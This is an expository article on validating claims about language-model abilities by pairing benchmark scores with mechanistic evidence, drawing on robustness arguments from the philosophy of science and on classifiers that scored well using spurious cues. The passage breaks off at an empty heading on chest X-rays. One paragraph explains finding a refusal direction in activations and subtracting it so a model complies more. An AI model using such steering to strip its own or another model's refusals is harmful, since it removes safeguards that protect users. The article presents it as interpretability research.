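# Checking Claims About AI Models with a Second Kind of Measurement: Behavioural and Mechanistic Evidence

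## What behavioural and mechanistic tests measure

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Companies and researchers test what such a model can do mainly by counting its correct answers on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers. This gives them behavioural evidence, which is based only on the model's inputs and outputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the network's internals. They get mechanistic evidence by recording or changing the model's activations (the numbers the network computes on the way from input to output) or its weights (the numbers it learned in training). A benchmark and a tool for decoding activations are both instruments, meaning procedures that measure a property of a model.

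The claim that a model can solve grade-school word problems may mean any of three things. One such problem, from the benchmark GSM8K, is to find the total thickness of four books. The first is 31 mm thick, the second is 50 mm, the third is 5 mm thinner than the second, and the fourth is twice as thick as the first, so the total is 31 + 50 + 45 + 62 = 188 mm. The claim may mean only that the model outputs 188, and the right number for most similar problems. It may mean that the model's activations contain the information needed for the answer, such as the third book's thickness of 45 mm. Or it may mean that the model computes the answer by the intended method, deriving 45 and 62 and then adding the four numbers.

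A model's score, the values it represents and the values it uses do not always match. A model that memorised the problem can output 188 without representing 45. A model can also represent 45 but never use it, or do all the arithmetic correctly and still be marked wrong because it wrote the answer in a format that the scoring program rejects.

### What a benchmark score leaves open

A benchmark score is the share of tasks on which the model's output matched the reference answer. Many different computations can produce the same score. Besides real ability, the most obvious explanation for a high score is that the training data included the test, which researchers call contamination.

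Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, contaminated models on purpose to measure the effect on their scores. They trained small models, with 34 million to 344 million parameters, from scratch on text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics with 5,000 test items. With ten copies or fewer, accuracy stayed near that of the uncontaminated models, which was practically zero. At about 100 copies it jumped to the ceiling. When the team changed only the wording or only the numbers in the problems, accuracy fell back to practically zero. Models this small could not do the mathematics, so their high scores can be attributed to memorisation. The result is harder to apply to a large model that has seen part of a test, because it may have both the memory and the skill, and its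 score would then mix the two in unknown proportion.

Memorised answers are one kind of shortcut, a way of getting a test right without the ability that the test is meant to measure. Matching patterns from training is a subtler one. Mondorf and Plank (2024), in *Beyond Accuracy*, surveyed studies of how models reach their answers. In one, Dziri and colleagues broke the models' written reasoning on a logic puzzle into graphs of partial results, and concluded that GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 were matching patterns similar to ones from training. This worked on familiar cases and failed on new or more complex ones. In another study, models did worse when the experimenters reordered an argument's premises, which doesn't change its logic. The models are long out of date, and many of the particular failures probably are too, but a pattern-matcher and a reasoner can still get the same mark on familiar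 items.

Reordering premises and changing numbers are behavioural tests, so behavioural testing can expose a shortcut if the tester has guessed what it might be. Even then, a single alteration may reveal little. Suppose a tester changes the colour of the books and checks that the answer stays at 188. A model that rightly ignores colour passes, but so does one that ignores the whole question and always prints 188. *One Perturbation Is Not Enough* (2026) works out when such tests have this flaw. The remedy is to combine several alterations, each of which rules out some of the systems that the others cannot distinguish.

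The wording of a problem can also affect whether a model solves it. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, had language models reword benchmark problems without changing the correct answer, about twenty times per problem on average, and tested eight open models on the results. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, solved the bookshelf problem in its original GSM8K wording, and again when the question was polite or the shelf belonged to an artist. When the rewording first asked for the thickness of each book, Phi-4 replied that there was not enough information. Across 500 GSM8K problems, its accuracy was 93.4 per cent on the original wording, 38.2 per cent when it had to answer every version of a problem correctly, and 99.2 per cent when one correct answer was enough.

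The 38.2 per cent looks worse than it is, because small chances of failure add up over twenty rewordings. If a model had a 5 per cent chance of failing on each rewording, and the failures were independent, it would answer all twenty correctly on only about 36 per cent of problems. An ordinary user words the question once. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) measured something closer to that situation, and found that paraphrasing science questions lowered the scores of two 7-billion-parameter models by 6 to 10 points. Extreme cases of formatting produce larger swings. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports a shift of 30 points from changing only the mark that separates the worked examples in a prompt, and *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found a gap of up to 76 points between formats with the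 same meaning. Those are worst cases that researchers found by looking for them. Even so, a difference of two or three points between two models on one wording means very little.

A low score can also misrepresent what a model can do. Mistral-7B got 9.0 per cent on a set of hard mathematics problems, but it solved 46.6 per cent of them in at least one version. Some of the difference may be luck over many attempts, though guessing helps less with open answers than with multiple choice. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, its expression on one occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), applies this distinction to language models. A model may fail a test because it cannot produce the required format, just as a child may fail because she misunderstood the question.

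### Five instruments that look inside

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its result to them. Components called attention heads copy information from one position in the text to another. Most methods for studying a model's internals record or alter the vectors as they pass through the layers.

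An attribution map scores each part of the input by its influence on the output. A common method uses the gradient, the rate at which the output would change if that part of the input changed slightly. In the bookshelf example, the map might mark the words "5 mm less" as influential. That would show that the answer is sensitive to those words, but not whether the model subtracts the 5 or does something else with it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, warn that different methods can give quite different maps for the same prediction. Some maps hardly change when the model's parameters do, although a description of the model should. Computing the gradient uses the network's interior, but the map relates input to output, and van Duijn and colleagues class it as behavioural evidence.

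A probe is a small predictor that researchers train to read a chosen quantity from the activations. To look for the third book's thickness, they would run the model on many versions of the problem with different numbers, record the activation vector $h$ at one layer, and fit a simple formula such as $\hat{y} = Wh + b$, where $\hat{y}$ is the predicted thickness and $W$ and $b$ are what the probe learns. If the formula works on new versions, the thickness is decodable from the activations, but the model may not have computed it. The third thickness is the second minus a number in the text, so if the activations hold those two numbers in a suitable form, the probe can do the subtraction itself. Researchers therefore compare a probe's accuracy with baselines. Even if the model does encode the thickness, later layers may not use it. If the probe fails, the activations may still contain the thickness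 in a form too complicated for that probe to extract.

Ablation tests what a component contributes by removing or neutralising it, for example by setting its output to zero or to its average. The best-known example involves repeated text. Given the sequence A B C A B, a model should continue with C. In a small two-layer model, researchers found an attention head that adds information about the previous token to each position, so the position of C also encodes that B came before it. At the final B, a later head, called the induction head, uses this information to locate C and copy it. When researchers ablate induction heads in small models of this kind, the models get worse at picking up patterns from their input.

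Such a loss shows that the component contributes to the behaviour under test. It does not show that the component does the job the researcher had in mind, and the removal may have damaged something else on the way. An ablation without effect is harder still to interpret. As Barez and colleagues stress, networks often hold the same information in several places, and another pathway can take over. The same caution applies to a finer version of the method, which removes just one direction $w$ from the activations, usually the direction a probe has found:

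$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^{\top}w}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

Activation patching replaces activations in one run with those from another. The original bookshelf has a total of 188 mm. In a second version, the second book is 60 mm thick and the third is 20 mm thinner than the second, so 40 mm. A researcher can record the activations at the end of the sentence about the third book in the second version and insert them at the same place in the original run. If they carry the finished thickness, the original's total should change to 31 + 50 + 40 + 62 = 183. If they carry only the instruction "20 mm less", the model will subtract 20 from the original 50 and arrive at 31 + 50 + 30 + 62 = 173. If the answer stays at 188, either the model uses nothing from the activations at that place or it gets the thickness another way.

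A result of 183 would be good evidence that the model computes the thickness and uses it, at least on this pair of inputs. It would not reveal the rest of the calculation. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit, a set of connected components that researchers have identified as responsible for a behaviour, typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in that behaviour.

Steering adds a direction to a model's activations, or subtracts one, to strengthen or weaken what the direction represents. Researchers often find the direction from a difference of averages. For refusal, they take the model's average activation on requests it refuses and subtract its average activation on requests it accepts, which gives $v$. While the model runs, they replace the activation $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Adding this direction makes the model refuse more, and subtracting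 it makes the model comply more, so the direction has a causal influence on refusal. However, the model may not rely on the direction in the same way when it isn't being steered. Strong steering can disturb several features at once, or produce the expected behaviour through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. A direction found on one set of prompts may also have little effect on another.

### Three levels of evidence

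Van Duijn and colleagues sort evidence about a model's abilities into levels, which they illustrate with a classic test from developmental psychology. In the test, Maxi leaves his chocolate in the blue cupboard, and somebody moves it to the green one while he is away. The test-taker has to say where Maxi will look for it.

At the behavioural level, researchers ask the model the question and score its answer. "Blue" is correct, but the story may have been in the model's training data, so they also try variants, such as cupboards with transparent doors. At the representational level, they test whether a probe can decode where Maxi believes the chocolate is, separately from where it really is. At the causal level, they change the encoded belief from blue to green and check whether the model then answers that Maxi will look in the green cupboard. The book calls this last level "mechanistic",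 but "causal" is clearer because probes also examine the model's internals.

The levels of evidence roughly match the three things a capability claim can mean. Behavioural evidence bears on whether the model gives right answers, representational evidence on whether it holds the needed information, and causal evidence on how it computes the answer. The match is loosest for causal evidence, because a successful intervention shows that the model uses a piece of information but not that its whole method is the intended one.

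The textbook rates how much evidence the literature offers at each level for five disputed abilities. For language models on their own, the ratings are these:

| Ability | Behavioural | Representational | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding language | extensive | growing | sparse |
| World models (internal maps of space or of a game board) | growing | growing | growing |
| Tracking others' beliefs | extensive | sparse | sparse |
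| Self-knowledge | growing | sparse | sparse |
| Consciousness | sparse | hardly any | sparse |

Van Duijn and colleagues conclude that behavioural evidence dominates in every area. Their ratings support this for language, beliefs and self-knowledge. For world models, they rate behavioural and mechanistic evidence at the same level, though the mechanistic evidence covers narrow domains such as board games.

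For agents (language models with software that lets them use tools and act over many steps), the causal column is empty for all five abilities. The representational column has one entry, which compares the design of agents with a theory of consciousness and doesn't decode any activations. Behavioural evidence is "sparse" at best. Causal evidence is missing partly because causal work requires access to a model's weights, which confines most researchers to small open models and narrow tasks. The developers of the largest models can do this work on their own systems, but outsiders have trouble replicating it.

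The textbook holds causal evidence to be the strongest of the three, a ranking that other researchers dispute. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of more behavioural testing, treats the two approaches as complementary: behavioural tests pick out a pattern, and mechanistic work investigates how the model produces it. In practice they also overlap. Ablation, patching and steering all end with somebody looking at what the model outputs. Barez and colleagues define the effect of an intervention as

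$$s = M(\text{normal run}) - M(\text{altered run})$$

where $M$ is a score computed from the model's output, for instance how strongly it prefers the right answer to a wrong one. Whatever is wrong with $M$ is then wrong with the causal evidence as well.

Schaeffer and colleagues found such a fault in the software they first used for scoring, EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness. It scored the benchmark's own reference solutions at about 70 per cent, and they worked with its developers to correct it. A patching experiment that took its $M$ from that code would have had the same bug. One that reused a benchmark's wording would be affected by any peculiarities of that wording, which is why Barez and colleagues recommend checking whether an intervention has the same effect across paraphrases. Shared errors matter because two instruments check each other well only if their errors are unrelated.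 A probe avoids sharing these errors because researchers score it against facts about the question, such as the 45 mm, and need not look at the model's answer. For the same reason, it cannot show that the model uses the information the probe finds.

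## Why a second instrument catches errors that repetition misses

Repeating a test helps reduce random error, which varies from run to run. Many models generate text partly at random, so a model may score unusually well on one run and badly on the next, and the average of several runs is more reliable than any one of them. Repetition doesn't reduce shared error, which shifts all the readings in the same direction because they depend on the same data, method or assumption. For example, the scoring software that gave MATH's own reference solutions about 70 per cent would have made the same mistakes on every run.

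### How far repetition can go

Suppose a researcher takes $n$ readings of the same ability. The error in each reading has a standard deviation of $s$, which is roughly its typical size. The errors of any two readings have a correlation of $r$, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the error in the average is then

$$\text{variance of the average} = s^2\left[r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right]$$

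The variance of the sum of the $n$ errors has $n$ terms of $s^2$, one for each reading, and $n(n-1)$ terms of $rs^2$, one for each ordered pair of different readings. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the average error, $rs^2 + (1-r)s^2/n$. Taking more readings shrinks the second term towards zero but doesn't change the first.

With $s$ = 10 points and $r$ = 0.6, a single reading has a typical error of 10 points. Averaging two readings from the same instrument reduces the error to 8.9 points, averaging ten reduces it to 8.0, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 7.8. Endless repetition would reduce it to $\sqrt{60}$, or 7.7 points. Averaging one reading from each of two instruments with uncorrelated errors reduces it to $\sqrt{50}$, or 7.1 points. Two instruments remain more accurate than endless repetition with one as long as the correlation between their errors is below 0.2. If their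 errors were uncorrelated but the second instrument's typical error were 12 points, the average of the two readings would be off by 7.8 points, about the same as a hundred repeats.

The shared error also can't be seen in the readings themselves. In this example, repeated readings would scatter by about 6.3 points around their own average. A researcher who took a hundred of them and treated them as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.6 points, when the real error is typically 7.8. The standard error would accurately measure the random error but leave out the shared error.

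A benchmark score and the result of a patching experiment are on different scales, so researchers can't average them. With tests this different, it makes more sense to ask how much each result should change a researcher's mind.

### An invented example with two tests

Imagine a model that either has a certain ability or relies on a shortcut. All the probabilities here are invented. Before any testing, the two possibilities are equally likely. A model with the ability passes a benchmark with probability 0.95, and a model with the shortcut passes with probability 0.30. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model has the ability, given that it passed, is

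$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.30} = 0.76$$

The researcher can now repeat the benchmark or use a different test. On a repeat, a model with the ability again passes with probability 0.95. A shortcut model that has passed once passes again with probability 0.90, because a shortcut that worked on these questions will usually work on them again. The different test is weaker than the benchmark, since a model with the ability passes it with probability only 0.80. A shortcut model passes it with probability 0.30. But its errors are independent of the benchmark's, so these figures also hold for models that have already passed the benchmark.

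| After one pass on the benchmark (0.76) | Passes the next test | Fails the next test |
|---|---|---|
| Same benchmark again | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Weaker, independent test | 0.89 | 0.48 |

The researcher learns almost nothing from a second pass on the benchmark, because a model is likely to pass again whether or not it has the ability. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a pass if the model has the ability divided by the probability if it lacks it, is 0.95/0.90, or 1.06, for the repeat. For the independent test it is 0.80/0.30, or 2.67. Even if every further repeat had a ratio of 1.06, it would take about eighteen more passes to match one pass on the independent test, and a model with the ability would pass that many times in a row only 40 per cent of the time. A failure on the independent test is also informative, since it lowers the researcher's confidence to slightly below where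 it started.

All of this depends on the tests being independent in a particular sense. Two good tests of the same ability will usually agree, so their results are not unrelated. What must be unrelated is whatever variation remains once it is settled whether the model has the ability. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, a paper in the philosophy of science, state this as a condition on two pieces of evidence $E_1$ and $E_2$ for a hypothesis $H$:

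$$P(E_1 \text{ and } E_2 \mid H) = P(E_1 \mid H)\,P(E_2 \mid H)$$

The same equation must also hold when $H$ is false. If it holds in both cases, the likelihood ratios multiply. In the example, the benchmark's ratio of 3.17 times the other test's ratio of 2.67 is about 8.4, and odds of 8.4 to 1 are a probability of 0.89.

The case where $H$ is false is harder to get right. A model can lack the ability in many ways; for instance, it may have memorised the test or be matching patterns from training. If such a model passes the benchmark, it is more likely to be a kind that does well on tests, and so more likely to pass the next one. Stegenga and Menon credit the general point to the philosopher Jonah Schupbach. If 70 per cent of the shortcut models that passed the benchmark also passed the second test, instead of 30 per cent, a pass on both would give a probability of 0.78, and the second test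 would add hardly more than a repeat of the benchmark.

### A matrix of traits and methods

Psychologists had a way to detect shared error by the end of the 1950s. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) defined reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by methods as similar as possible, and said that validity requires agreement between methods as different as possible. They considered the difference between reliability and validity a matter of degree, because methods can be more or less independent.

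They argue that every test score reflects both a trait and a method. In a 1934 study, pupils rated their classmates' courtesy and honesty, and the two ratings correlated at 0.74. Courteous children may be more honest, or the pupils may have been recording a general good or bad opinion of each classmate. The honesty ratings correlated at only 0.12 with a word-association test of honesty, which fits the second explanation. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to measure at least two traits with at least two methods.

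Campbell and Fiske's matrix gives the correlation between every pair of measures. This small example comes from their excerpt of a 1937 study of animal drives. The experimenter measured hunger and thirst with both an obstruction box, where an animal has to get past a barrier to reach its goal, and an activity wheel, where it runs.

| | Hunger, box | Thirst, box | Hunger, wheel | Thirst, wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
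| Hunger, box | (0.58) | | | |
| Thirst, box | 0.54 | (not reported) | | |
| Hunger, wheel | **0.48** | 0.31 | (0.83) | |
| Thirst, wheel | 0.35 | **0.33** | 0.87 | (0.92) |

Figures in round brackets are reliabilities, and bold figures are correlations between different methods of measuring the same trait. Campbell and Fiske require the bold figures to be well above zero, which they call convergent validity. They also require each bold figure to be higher than the correlations between measures that share neither trait nor method. Hunger meets this second requirement, since 0.48 is higher than 0.35 and 0.31, but thirst narrowly misses it, since 0.33 is lower than 0.35.

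A stricter requirement is that measurements of one trait by two methods should correlate more strongly than measurements of two traits by one method. Hunger and thirst both fail this test. The wheel's measures of hunger and thirst correlate at 0.87, which is about as high as their reliabilities. The wheel therefore hardly distinguishes a hungry animal from a thirsty one, and perhaps it mostly records how active the animal is. Someone who had only repeated the wheel test for thirst would have seen a reliability of 0.92, the best in the table, and had no reason to suspect a problem. A further requirement, that the traits should be related in the same pattern whatever the method, takes at least three traits to check.

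A similar matrix for language models might have arithmetic and tracking others' beliefs as its traits, and benchmarks and probes as its methods. If the arithmetic benchmark correlated more strongly with the belief benchmark than with the arithmetic probe, the two benchmarks would probably share something other than the abilities they are named for, such as a multiple-choice format. These correlations have to be computed across many individuals. The psychologist needed only a class of schoolchildren, but a researcher studying language models would need dozens of models with accessible weights, and a probe for each.

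What counts as a method effect also depends on the purpose of the test. Campbell and Fiske give the example of a tendency to agree with whatever a questionnaire proposes, which some testers want to exclude and others want to study. Similarly, a model's skill at following a required format distorts a test of arithmetic but is what a test of instruction-following is meant to measure.

### Microscopes, molecules and robustness

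In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), the philosopher William Wimsatt called a result robust if it stays the same across several independent ways of deriving or measuring it. He learned of the idea from the biologist Richard Levins and credited Campbell with contributing most to its analysis. Wimsatt explained the advantage with a calculation from reliability engineering. If each of $m$ independent methods fails with probability $p_0$, they all fail together with probability $p_0^m$. Three such methods that each fail one time in ten will all fail together one time in a thousand. By contrast, an argument that depends on ten steps, each of which fails one time in ten, holds up only 35 per cent of the time. If the three methods always fail on the same occasions, the chance that all three fail is one in ten, the same as for a single method.

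The philosopher Ian Hacking made a similar argument about microscopes in 1983. A structure that appears in a cell under one microscope may be an artefact of the instrument. If it also appears under microscopes that work on different principles, which he called "essentially unrelated chunks of physics", it is much more likely to be in the cell. This agreement doesn't rule out errors introduced before the cell reached the microscope.

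The standard example in this literature is the physicist Jean Perrin's case for the existence of molecules. Perrin compared estimates from different methods for Avogadro's number, which is the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance (about $6 \times 10^{23}$). *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* (Stegenga, 2009) lists the methods that philosophers cite: Brownian motion (the jittering of small particles in a liquid), alpha decay, X-ray diffraction, blackbody radiation and electrochemistry. If molecules did not exist, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for such different phenomena to give the same number.

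Agreement on a number is stronger evidence than agreement on yes or no, because two worthless methods will often both give "yes" but would rarely both arrive at a figure near $6 \times 10^{23}$. The patching experiment on the bookshelf problem is therefore stronger when the researcher predicts in advance that the total will be 183 mm than when they predict only that the answer will change.

According to Soler, Trizio and colleagues (2012), in *Characterizing the Robustness of Science*, reviewers often hold up a paper until its authors can support the result in a second way. They add that scientists may treat a result as solid for reasons other than robustness, such as how much later work depends on it.

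### Agreement produced by a common assumption

Hacking's argument has a well-known counterexample. In the 1950s and 1960s, cell biologists thought they had found a new structure in bacteria, the mesosome. One of them, Philip Fitz-James, saw it under both light and electron microscopes, in cells preserved in several different ways. Biochemists went on to purify mesosomes and study their function. Most scientists now think that mesosomes were artefacts. Stegenga and Menon explain that the observations relied on a shared technique for preparing samples, so using different microscopes could not expose the error. New preservation methods helped to expose it. The philosopher Robert Hudson disputes the historical lesson, arguing that scientists changed their minds because they trusted one method more than the others, and cared less about how many methods agreed.

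Shared assumptions can be just as widespread in theoretical work. Wimsatt describes twelve mathematical models from the debate over whether natural selection acts on groups as well as on individuals. The models were built by biologists with different sympathies, yet nearly all implied that group selection would rarely matter. When the biologist Michael Wade tested it on flour beetles, group selection was strong enough to overpower opposing individual selection. Wade then examined the models and found five unrealistic assumptions, each of which made group selection look weaker. Every model relied on at least three of them, and five models relied on all five. Another model in the same tradition would probably have produced the same result.

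Evidence with a shared weakness may still point to the truth. In 1944 Oswald Avery and colleagues gave six kinds of evidence that the substance which transforms one type of bacterium into another is DNA. For example, they analysed the substance's chemical composition and found that an enzyme that breaks down DNA made it inactive. But all six came from the same purified extract, and critics replied that up to 5 per cent of it could have been protein, too little for the tests of the time to detect. Avery's conclusion was correct, but the critics were right that six tests on one possibly impure extract were weaker evidence than they seemed.

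Stegenga and Menon add that different materials and theories don't guarantee independence. They imagine a murder in which half the suspects are from La Jolla and the murderer has blond hair and type A blood. Among the La Jolla suspects, 60 per cent are blond and 60 per cent have type A blood, compared with 40 per cent for each feature among the others. Each clue on its own therefore raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla. But only 20 per cent of the La Jolla suspects have both features, compared with 40 per cent of the others, so together the clues lower that probability from one half to one third. Hair analysis and blood typing have nothing in common as techniques, but the clues are dependent because of how the two features are distributed among the suspects. Stegenga and Menon admit that the example is contrived and don't claim that such cases are common.

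It is hard to establish that two instruments are independent. Stegenga notes that scientists often calibrate a new technique against an old one, in which case agreement between the two proves little. Similarly, a researcher who tries twenty probes and keeps the one that best matches the benchmark could copy the benchmark's errors into the probe, even though the benchmark measures answers and the probe measures activations. Two instruments that work differently can also agree and miss the same fault, as two kinds of measurement did for a model trained on routes through a city.

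The objection is a good reason to be careful, but the variance formula shows that a second instrument can still help without being fully independent of the first. Stegenga and Menon also accept that two methods may safely share an assumption that is beyond reasonable doubt, such as the wave theory of light, so only doubtful shared assumptions matter. If a benchmark and a patching experiment share their wording or scoring code, a researcher can change the shared part and check whether the results still agree. Assumptions that nobody has thought of remain a problem, and Wade's experiment was useful because nobody had to guess them beforehand.

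### When the instruments disagree

Stegenga's main objection is that several kinds of evidence on one question usually conflict. In such cases, he argues, robustness is "worse than useless" because the variety of the evidence created the difficulty. His example is the evidence in 2009 on how influenza spreads. Clinicians believed that it spread by contact and large droplets, because outbreaks rarely covered long distances and staff seldom caught it without close contact with a patient. Some virologists thought that it could travel through the air, based on mathematical models and a case in which one passenger on a grounded aeroplane infected many others. Health authorities had to decide which masks to buy. British guidelines appealed to the "balance of evidence" but had no method for weighing it.

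Some of the evidence on such a question is inconsistent. Other results differ so much in form that comparing them requires further assumptions, which is common with language models. If a model gives the wrong total for the bookshelf but a probe correctly decodes 45 mm, both readings can be accurate. They conflict only if we assume that both instruments measure the same thing.

Wimsatt's method included explaining disagreements, and he recommended using them to recalibrate instruments and find the limits of a result. For example, the twelve models agreed, so a researcher who wanted only agreement could have stopped there. But the beetle experiment contradicted them, and the contradiction led Wade to the assumptions behind their agreement.

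This reply shows that disagreement is useful for finding errors, but it doesn't answer Stegenga's question of how much to believe in the meantime. In the invented example, Bayes' rule turned one pass and one failure into a probability of 0.48, but only because the chances of a false pass and a false failure were given. Nobody has measured those chances for most probes and patching experiments. Some researchers argue on Bayesian grounds that mechanistic evidence deserves extra weight for language models, but the size of that weight depends on the same unknown numbers. Relevance also matters, because a careful causal experiment on a small open model may be better science, while a rough benchmark on the model people actually use is closer to what they want to know.

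### Benchmarks in a network of measures

A second instrument may not be enough if the ability itself is poorly defined. Two tests of "reasoning" can agree because both leave out the same part of it. Philosophers and psychologists use the term construct validity for the question of whether a test measures the theoretical ability it is meant to measure. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that no benchmark can settle that question alone.

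In 1955, the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed defining an ability by its place in a nomological network, meaning its relations to other abilities and to observable results. Trochim, in *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, an online guide to research methods, explains that Campbell and Fiske designed their matrix partly because the network was useful in theory but gave researchers no practical procedure.

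Freiesleben's procedure sets out the network before anyone writes test questions. For reasoning, he borrows a well-supported theory of human abilities, in which reasoning consists of narrower tasks, such as continuing a sequence of numbers or solving a syllogism. The theory leads him to expect reasoning to rise with working memory, and he expects it to be unrelated to emotional intelligence. Researchers then build a benchmark for each task, combine the task scores into a reasoning score, and check the predicted relations across many models. The benchmark passes if reasoning scores rise with working memory but not with emotional intelligence. Otherwise, either the benchmark or the network needs revision.

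A theory of human minds may not fit language models. Freiesleben accepts that the network may have to change, but thinks the human theory is the best place to start, because people who read that a model can "reason" will understand the word as they do for humans. A more practical problem is that larger models tend to do better on nearly everything, so scores for reasoning and emotional intelligence will probably rise together across models of different sizes, even if the two abilities have little to do with each other.

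For now, he rejects the stricter view that a test is valid only if something real inside the test-taker causes the score. Mechanistic research could in principle find such a cause in a language model, but most of its successes so far concern narrow matters such as addition or a single landmark. His alternative doesn't require finding a cause, but if every measure in the network is a text benchmark, the correlations may come partly from what text benchmarks have in common. Campbell and Fiske found the same danger in the activity wheel. Adding more abilities to the network doesn't remove this danger, but measuring the same abilities with a second method might, and even a narrow mechanistic test could serve as that method.

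When benchmark scores conflict with evidence from inside the network, Freiesleben advises researchers to doubt the benchmark first, because methods for validating benchmarks are still immature. Methods for validating probes and patching experiments are immature too, so researchers cannot use his rule to decide which to doubt when a benchmark and a mechanistic test disagree.

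## Horse photographs and chest X-rays: accurate classifiers that used the wrong evidence

When a benchmark and a test of a model's internals give conflicting results, researchers can sometimes resolve the conflict with a further experiment. Two well-known examples involve an image classifier that recognised horses and another that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Both had excellent scores, but attribution maps, which mark the pixels that most influenced an answer, suggested that they were using details unrelated to horses or disease. The researchers tested this by editing those details and checking whether the answers changed.

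### The source tag

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with objects from 20 classes. One was a deep neural network already trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of pictures. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of system that converts the edges and textures in eight overlapping regions of a picture into a long list of numbers, then takes a weighted sum of those numbers.

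The older Fisher vector classifier did almost as well as the network on horses, with an average precision of 80.45 per cent against 81.60 per cent. (Average precision is 100 per cent if a classifier ranks every picture with a horse above every picture without one.) Such a small gap was unusual, because across all 20 classes the network averaged 72.12 per cent and the Fisher vector classifier 59.99 per cent.

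The network's maps highlighted the horse and its rider. The Fisher vector classifier's maps were brightest in the lower left corner of some photographs, over a source tag (a small copyright mark). Lapuschkin and colleagues searched the data and found such tags in about a fifth of the horse photographs. Apparently nobody had noticed them before, although the benchmark had been widely used for years.

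They then removed the tag from a photograph of a horse and added it to a picture of a sports car. The Fisher vector classifier gave these answers:

| | With the tag | Without the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | horse | not a horse |
| Sports car on a meadow | horse | not a horse |

In all four pictures the answer depended on the tag. Removing the tag hardly affected the neural network's answers, so the edit had not spoiled the picture of the horse.

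Researchers call this kind of shortcut the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was responding to subtle facial expressions and could not answer when he could not see the questioner's face.

Lapuschkin and colleagues write that the classifier relied mainly on the tag. That fits the tagged photographs, but the classifier must also have used other cues, because four fifths of the horse photographs had no tag and it could not have reached 80 per cent using the tag alone.

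### From the answer back to the pixels

The team made its maps with a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. The calculation starts from the classifier's score for "horse" and divides it among the units in the layer below, in proportion to how much each contributed. It repeats the division layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. If unit $j$ has relevance $R_j$, a unit $i$ in the layer below receives

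$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{k} z_{kj}}\,R_j$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of $i$ to $j$, typically the activation of $i$ times the weight of the connection. Each unit passes on exactly what it received, so the relevance of all the pixels adds up to the original score.

Suppose the score for "horse" is 10, and two units contribute 8 and 2. The first unit got three quarters of its input from the tag and one quarter from the horse, so it passes 6 to the tag and 2 to the horse. The second got one quarter from the tag and three quarters from the horse, so it passes 0.5 to the tag and 1.5 to the horse. The tag ends up with 6.5 and the horse with 3.5.

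Contributions can be negative and can nearly cancel, which would make the fractions enormous, so the method has several variants. For the Fisher vector classifier, the team added a small constant to the denominator. At the bottom layer, they shared the relevance equally among the pixels of each patch, which made these maps coarser than the network's.

Relevance differs from the gradient. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared the two on a network that played the video game Breakout. The relevance maps highlighted the ball, while the gradient maps were strongest at the places around it that the ball would have to move to in order to change the network's prediction most.

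A relevance map, like a gradient map, relates a classifier's input to its output, but calculating it doesn't involve comparing the classifier's answers with the benchmark's labels. The classifier scored higher because tags and horses appeared together in the photographs, but this could not make the map look better.

### Sorting the maps into groups

Inspecting maps one at a time is slow, and a person may overlook what they aren't expecting. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, which sorts maps by similarity. They shrank each map to 20 by 20 values and linked it to the maps most like it. A matrix $W$ records the links, with 1 for a link and 0 for none, and a diagonal matrix $D$ holds the number of links that each map has. The analysis uses

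$$L = D - W$$

Every row of $L$ adds up to zero. If the maps form separate groups with no links between them, take a vector $v$ that is 1 for the members of one group and 0 for everything else. Then $Lv = 0$. Each group provides one such vector, so the number of zero eigenvalues of $L$ is the number of groups. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so researchers look for several eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump. (The team used a rescaled version of $L$, which has the same property.)

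The eigenvalues for the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps jumped clearly after the third and fourth. The four groups were a horse with its rider; hurdles and other riding equipment; a tag in an upright picture; and a tag in a wide picture. The first two include the cues that the classifier needed for untagged photographs. The team found only one main group when they sorted the photographs instead of the maps, or when they sorted the neural network's maps. The division therefore came from the classifier's strategies rather than obvious differences between the pictures. A person still has to look at the groups and decide which strategies are acceptable.

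The method also found a fault in the neural network, which had looked sound on horses. As with the mesosome, the fault came from how the samples were prepared. The network accepts only square pictures, so the team had filled the borders by repeating the pixels at the edge. For aeroplanes, the network's second-best class at 88.08 per cent, this mostly produced a band of plain blue, which the network was using to recognise them. The team had already inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye and had not noticed this. When they changed how they filled the borders, the network's output changed strongly.

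### COVID-19 in chest radiographs

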